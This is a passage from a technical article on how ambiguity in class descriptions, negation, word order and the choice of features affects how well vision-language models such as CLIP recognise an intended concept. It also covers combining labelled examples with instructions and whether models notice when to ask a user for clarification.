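| What a verb phrase refers to | 96.5% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 94.0% |
| What a prepositional phrase refers to | 92.5% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| What a pronoun refers to | 94.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| What an omitted phrase would be | 89.6% | 71.1% | 83.2% | 67.0% |
| Which nouns an adjective describes | 89.5% | 87.5% | 90.5% | 82.0% |
| Which nouns a word like "flying" describes | 94.5% | 82.5% | 84.5% | 73.0% |
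| How "and" and "or" group the words | 93.3% | 73.0% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| Average | 92.9% | 83.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Gemini was about as accurate as people on several types of ambiguity, but clearly worse on those involving omitted phrases or the words "and" and "or". Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 78.9% per picture, compared with 81.9% for the standard version.

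In this test, the picture shows which interpretation is right. A user who describes a class has a harder problem, because the photograph doesn't show which interpretation they meant. If the description is "white ducks and geese", a grey goose belongs to the class only if "white" applies just to the ducks. But the results suggest that a strong model can usually apply an interpretation once someone has written it out, so "white ducks and white geese" should be enough in most cases.

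### Class names that mention the background

Since "landbird" can mean any bird on land, a person might accept "a photo of a landbird" for a gull in a field. Similarly, "urban car" can also mean a car in a city.

Naming types of car, as Sarridis and colleagues did for UrbanCars, avoids this. However, a short list may leave out some members of the class, and their template produces odd phrases such as "a photo of a truck car".

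Someone working with Waterbirds could likewise write "gull" and "pelican" instead of "waterbird". These words don't mention water, but their embeddings may still reflect the background, since CLIP's prompt for "camel" matched images of empty deserts.

A user who makes a list also has to decide borderline cases. Sagawa and colleagues count only seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds. By that rule a kingfisher is a landbird, although it dives for fish. A user who wrote just "waterbird" might well have expected it to be included.

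### What counts as part of the concept?

The terms "core" and "spurious" are also hard to define. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked online workers to judge which features of ImageNet classes were spurious. In their first trials, they defined a spurious feature as one that could be absent without changing the object's label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognisable without them.

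The workers had applied the definition correctly, but it didn't express what the researchers meant. Singla and Feizi therefore changed it. A core feature became one that is part of the object's definition, and a spurious feature one that is not, even if it often appears with the object. The two definitions can disagree in both directions:

| Feature | First definition | Second definition |
|---|---|---|
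| Limbs of a dog | Spurious, since the dog is recognisable without them | Core |
| Water around a drake | Spurious | Spurious |
| Keys around a space bar | Arguably core, since a space bar alone is hard to recognise | Spurious |

The first definition is about what is needed to recognise an object, and the second is about what the object consists of. Methods in earlier sections also differ on this. ASPIRE removes things from a picture to see whether the classifier fails, which is close to the first definition, whereas Tian and colleagues counted a feature as spurious if it belonged to a separate object.

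The main study used the second definition. Workers were told that a baby is not part of a bassinet and a tree branch is not part of a bird, but that whiskers are part of a cat. They judged five features for each of 232 classes, and saw five pictures and heat maps of the relevant regions for each feature. Five workers judged each feature, and the majority decided. They marked 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious, including all five for each of "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

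Singla and Feizi also give a formal definition. If $L$ is the label, $C$ the core features and $S$ the spurious ones, then

$$P(L \mid C, S) = P(L \mid C).$$

Once the core features are known, the spurious ones give no further information about the label. They call this definition incomplete because other factors may affect the relationship. It also cannot distinguish core from spurious features when the two are completely correlated, since the equation then holds equally well with $C$ and $S$ swapped, so a person still has to decide which features are core.

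### Negation

A description such as "a beach with no people" is clear to people, but models like CLIP often embed it much as they would "a beach with people". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tests this with NegBench, which has about 79,000 examples. In one task, the model chooses among four sentences about a picture. On photographs from the VOC2007 dataset, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer stated what was in the picture, and 3% of the time when it stated only what was missing.

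Guessing would score 25%, so CLIP did far worse than chance on the second kind of question. A model that ignores the word "not" would be expected to do this, because only the false sentence names something in the picture. For a picture of a dog, such a model would prefer "This image does not include a dog" to the true sentence "This image does not include a cat". Most of the models did often choose sentences that denied the presence of a visible object.

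Larger encoders did no better, at least between 86 million and 632 million parameters. Medical models had the same weakness. On chest X-rays, accuracy fell by 15.8 points for BiomedCLIP and 33.2 points for CONCH when the models had to decide whether an image showed a condition, rather than which of two conditions it showed.

A user who wants CLIP to ignore the background should therefore be careful about mentioning it. In the two-axis example, the waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.6 to a perfect "waterbird" prompt at (1, 0). If adding "not on water" moved the prompt to (0.6, 0.8), the similarity would drop to −0.28. Projection avoids this problem because the user describes the background in positive terms, and subtraction replaces the negation in words.

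Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on millions of synthetic captions that contained negation. They report a 10% increase in recall when searching for images with negated queries. The improvement on multiple-choice questions is less certain, since the paper reports both 28% and 40%. The style of the training captions also matters. ConCLIP, an earlier model trained on negated captions from fixed templates, was less biased towards affirmative sentences but no more accurate overall, because it gave sentences of the form "A but not B" almost the same embedding whatever A and B were. More recently, *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) tries to handle negated descriptions by using positive evidence.

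Chat models also have trouble with negation. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 negated two-choice questions, and accuracy was substantially lower than on the original questions. As models got larger, performance first fell and then rose. This may be because the smallest models mostly guess, medium-sized ones ignore the "not", and only the largest take it into account. If so, the strongest models of late 2026 may have much less difficulty.

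### Word order and written words

Word order can change which object a description attributes a property to. If a text encoder simply added up a vector for each word, "a red cube and a blue sphere" would have the same embedding as "a blue cube and a red sphere". CLIP's encoder is more complex, but its training does little to make it use word order. A batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so the words alone are usually enough to find the right picture. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made this argument in 2023, after finding that CLIP and similar models often confused pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse".

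The problem may affect the group prompts for Waterbirds. "A waterbird on land" and "a landbird on water" are made of the same parts, and they describe the two groups where it matters most that CLIP distinguishes the bird from the background. Group prompts worked reasonably well after mean-centring, so the two embeddings can't be identical, but any similarity between them makes the task harder.

Yuksekgonul's team made a repaired model, NegCLIP, by adding captions with rearranged words to the training data, but the repair did not extend to negation. When Alhamoud and colleagues added negation to the captions for pairs of images that differed by a single object, NegCLIP's recall fell by 23.0 points, the largest drop among the models they tested.

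CLIP can also mistake writing in a picture for the thing it names. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Web captions often repeat the text on a sign or a book cover, so training rewards a model for reading it. On HappyFaces, the prompt "a happy face" might therefore match the word "HAPPY" on an unsmiling face. "A smiling face" would be a safer prompt because it doesn't repeat the written word.

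### Choosing the features in advance

Even when a description is clear and the model reads it correctly, its author has chosen which features to mention. Armstrong, whose work on concept extrapolation appears in the first section, sees this as a basic limit on what language can do. Describing the same situation differently can lead to a different verdict, and he thinks most of the skill is in choosing the relevant features.

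His main example is the story that Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Everyone sides with Diogenes, because a chicken is obviously not a human. But suppose the story said only that Diogenes was holding a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. Most people would conclude that the fellow was human, since being small, pale or stupid doesn't stop someone from being human.

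Armstrong gave Claude Fable 5 a version of this. In his prompt, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener then grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says he is too small, pale and stupid to count. Claude answered that the fellow was human. It recognised the similarity to the story about Plato and suggested that the listener should have used a plucked bird, but it did not consider that the fellow might be a plucked bird.

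This is weak evidence that the model reasons worse than people do. It is one prompt, Armstrong acknowledges that it was misleading, and many human readers would probably give the same answer. But it does illustrate his logical point that careful reasoning about a description can't recover a fact the description leaves out. The model therefore needs to notice that something may be missing.

Critics have replied that the chicken example mostly shows how little information a short phrase contains. The people watching Diogenes could see the bird, whereas the language model had only a few words. These critics think a model that could describe the scene well would have no trouble. Armstrong agrees that such a model would solve this case, but he expects scene descriptions to fail in unfamiliar situations, and he notes that self-driving cars still need human oversight. He also accepts that both sides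 can find support in the evidence, since models keep improving while new failures keep appearing.

For recognition by a vision-language model, the critics' reply is fairly strong, because the model's input includes the photograph, which shows the chicken. Armstrong's objection applies more strongly to methods that first turn images into captions. In Bias-to-Text and SPELUNKA, a feature missing from the captions cannot appear in the results.

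Better vision does less to settle which concept the user means. A complete description of a cow on a beach would include both the animal and the sand, without showing which of them the label "cow" was supposed to track in the training images. The word itself makes this clear because people already agree on what it means. Heart transplantation raised a question about death that had not come up under the old definition, and a more accurate description of the patient would not have resolved it.

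### Examples together with instructions

Labelled examples and descriptions can rule out different concepts, so a user can combine them. The intended concept should be in both $E$, the set of concepts that fit the examples, and $D$, the set that fit the description. Together they identify the concept when $E \cap D$ contains only one. Examples of cows on grass fit both the animal and the ground, but the word "cow" fits only the animal. With examples of waterbirds on water, adding the description "waterbird" still leaves both the species and the background possible if the word can also mean a bird on water.

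In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of combination with text. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, uses sentences with two features, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions an animal and an outdoor location. The task is to label sentences X or Y according to one of the features. People and models were first given two labelled sentences whose labels fitted either feature. When the instruction left out the relevant feature, people and many of the models were right about half the time. When the instruction named it, people were perfect on all but one of the six tasks, and the best model came close.

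Without an informative instruction, more examples can also identify the feature. If two concepts disagree on a share $r$ of the examples, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen labelled examples all fit both is

$$(1-r)^n.$$

With $r = 50\%$, five examples leave a 3% chance that the task is still ambiguous. With $r = 5\%$, as in the Waterbirds training set, it takes 59 examples to bring that chance below 5%. When the correlation is complete, $r$ is zero and no number of examples can resolve the ambiguity, but a clear instruction still can.

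The best model did better than the human participants over a series of 20 sentences, but both fell short of an ideal learner, which would always be right once the examples had ruled out one feature. After Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 272 ambiguous sets of examples from four of the tasks, it matched the best model on the other two. Fine-tuning on similar examples without the ambiguity didn't help. All these models are now old, and the sentences came from simple templates.

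In *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, Yu and Mooney (2022) combined words with visual examples. They trained a simulated robot arm to put objects into containers, then gave it new tasks. A demonstration might show the arm putting a fountain vase into a red container at the front left of the table. If the containers are in different places the next time, the robot can't tell whether the vase belongs in the red container, the front one or the left one. An instruction such as "put the fountain vase in the red container" resolves this, while the demonstration shows what a fountain vase looks like.

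| Information about the new task | Success, new objects, colours and shapes | Success, new colours and shapes only |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 17.1% | 25.4% |
| One demonstration | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| Both | 25.8% | 31.6% |

Using both was best in each case, although the gains over the better single source were only five or six points, with standard deviations between two and six. In the first case, the researchers had to fine-tune the robot on 50 more demonstrations of each task to reach the same level without instructions. The success rates are low for a task with three objects and two containers, where a robot that handled everything perfectly but chose at random would succeed 16.7% of the time. Part of the difficulty was moving the objects and recognising new ones, which no description would fix.

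GALS divides the work between a phrase and labelled images in a similar way.

### Asking the user

When the examples and the description are both ambiguous, a model could ask a question, but it has to notice the ambiguity to know when to ask. *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice ambiguity, using 480 Japanese instructions to a household robot, each with a picture from the robot's point of view. Some instructions had ambiguous wording, such as "put it on the table". Others were clearly worded but fitted several things in the picture, such as "pass me the mug" when there were two mugs.

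The researchers first asked models whether each instruction was ambiguous. They then measured how often a model located the right object, with the instruction alone and with the earlier conversation between the person and the robot. These are the results for Qwen3-VL:

| Type of ambiguity | Model notices it | Right object, instruction alone | Right object, with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects of the same kind | 32.8% | 55.2% | 62.1% |
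| Several objects with the same attribute | 54.5% | 52.7% | 67.3% |
| Unclear pronoun | 96.7% | 21.3% | 63.9% |
| Object left out of the sentence | 100% | 24.1% | 84.5% |

The model almost always detected unclear wording but missed two-thirds of the cases with several similar objects. A robot that asked for clarification only when this model reported an ambiguity would usually have picked up one of several similar mugs without asking. One Japanese model labelled every instruction ambiguous, so a robot relying on it would have asked unnecessarily whenever the instruction was clear.

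Conversation helped most when the ambiguity came from the wording. Its content produced the gain, because replacing it with irrelevant talk of the same kind removed nearly all of the benefit, while shuffling the order of the remarks made little difference. In about a quarter of the ambiguous cases, Cecchinato and colleagues deliberately wrote a conversation that didn't resolve the ambiguity, so the gains in the table are smaller than a good answer would produce. They supplied the conversations themselves and did not test whether a model could ask a useful question.

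The cow problem is more like the two mugs than the unclear pronoun, because the word "cow" is clear but the labelled pictures fit two concepts. A model that looks for ambiguity only in the wording would not ask for clarification. DivDis offers a way around this, since it already asks a person to label the images on which its heads disagree most.
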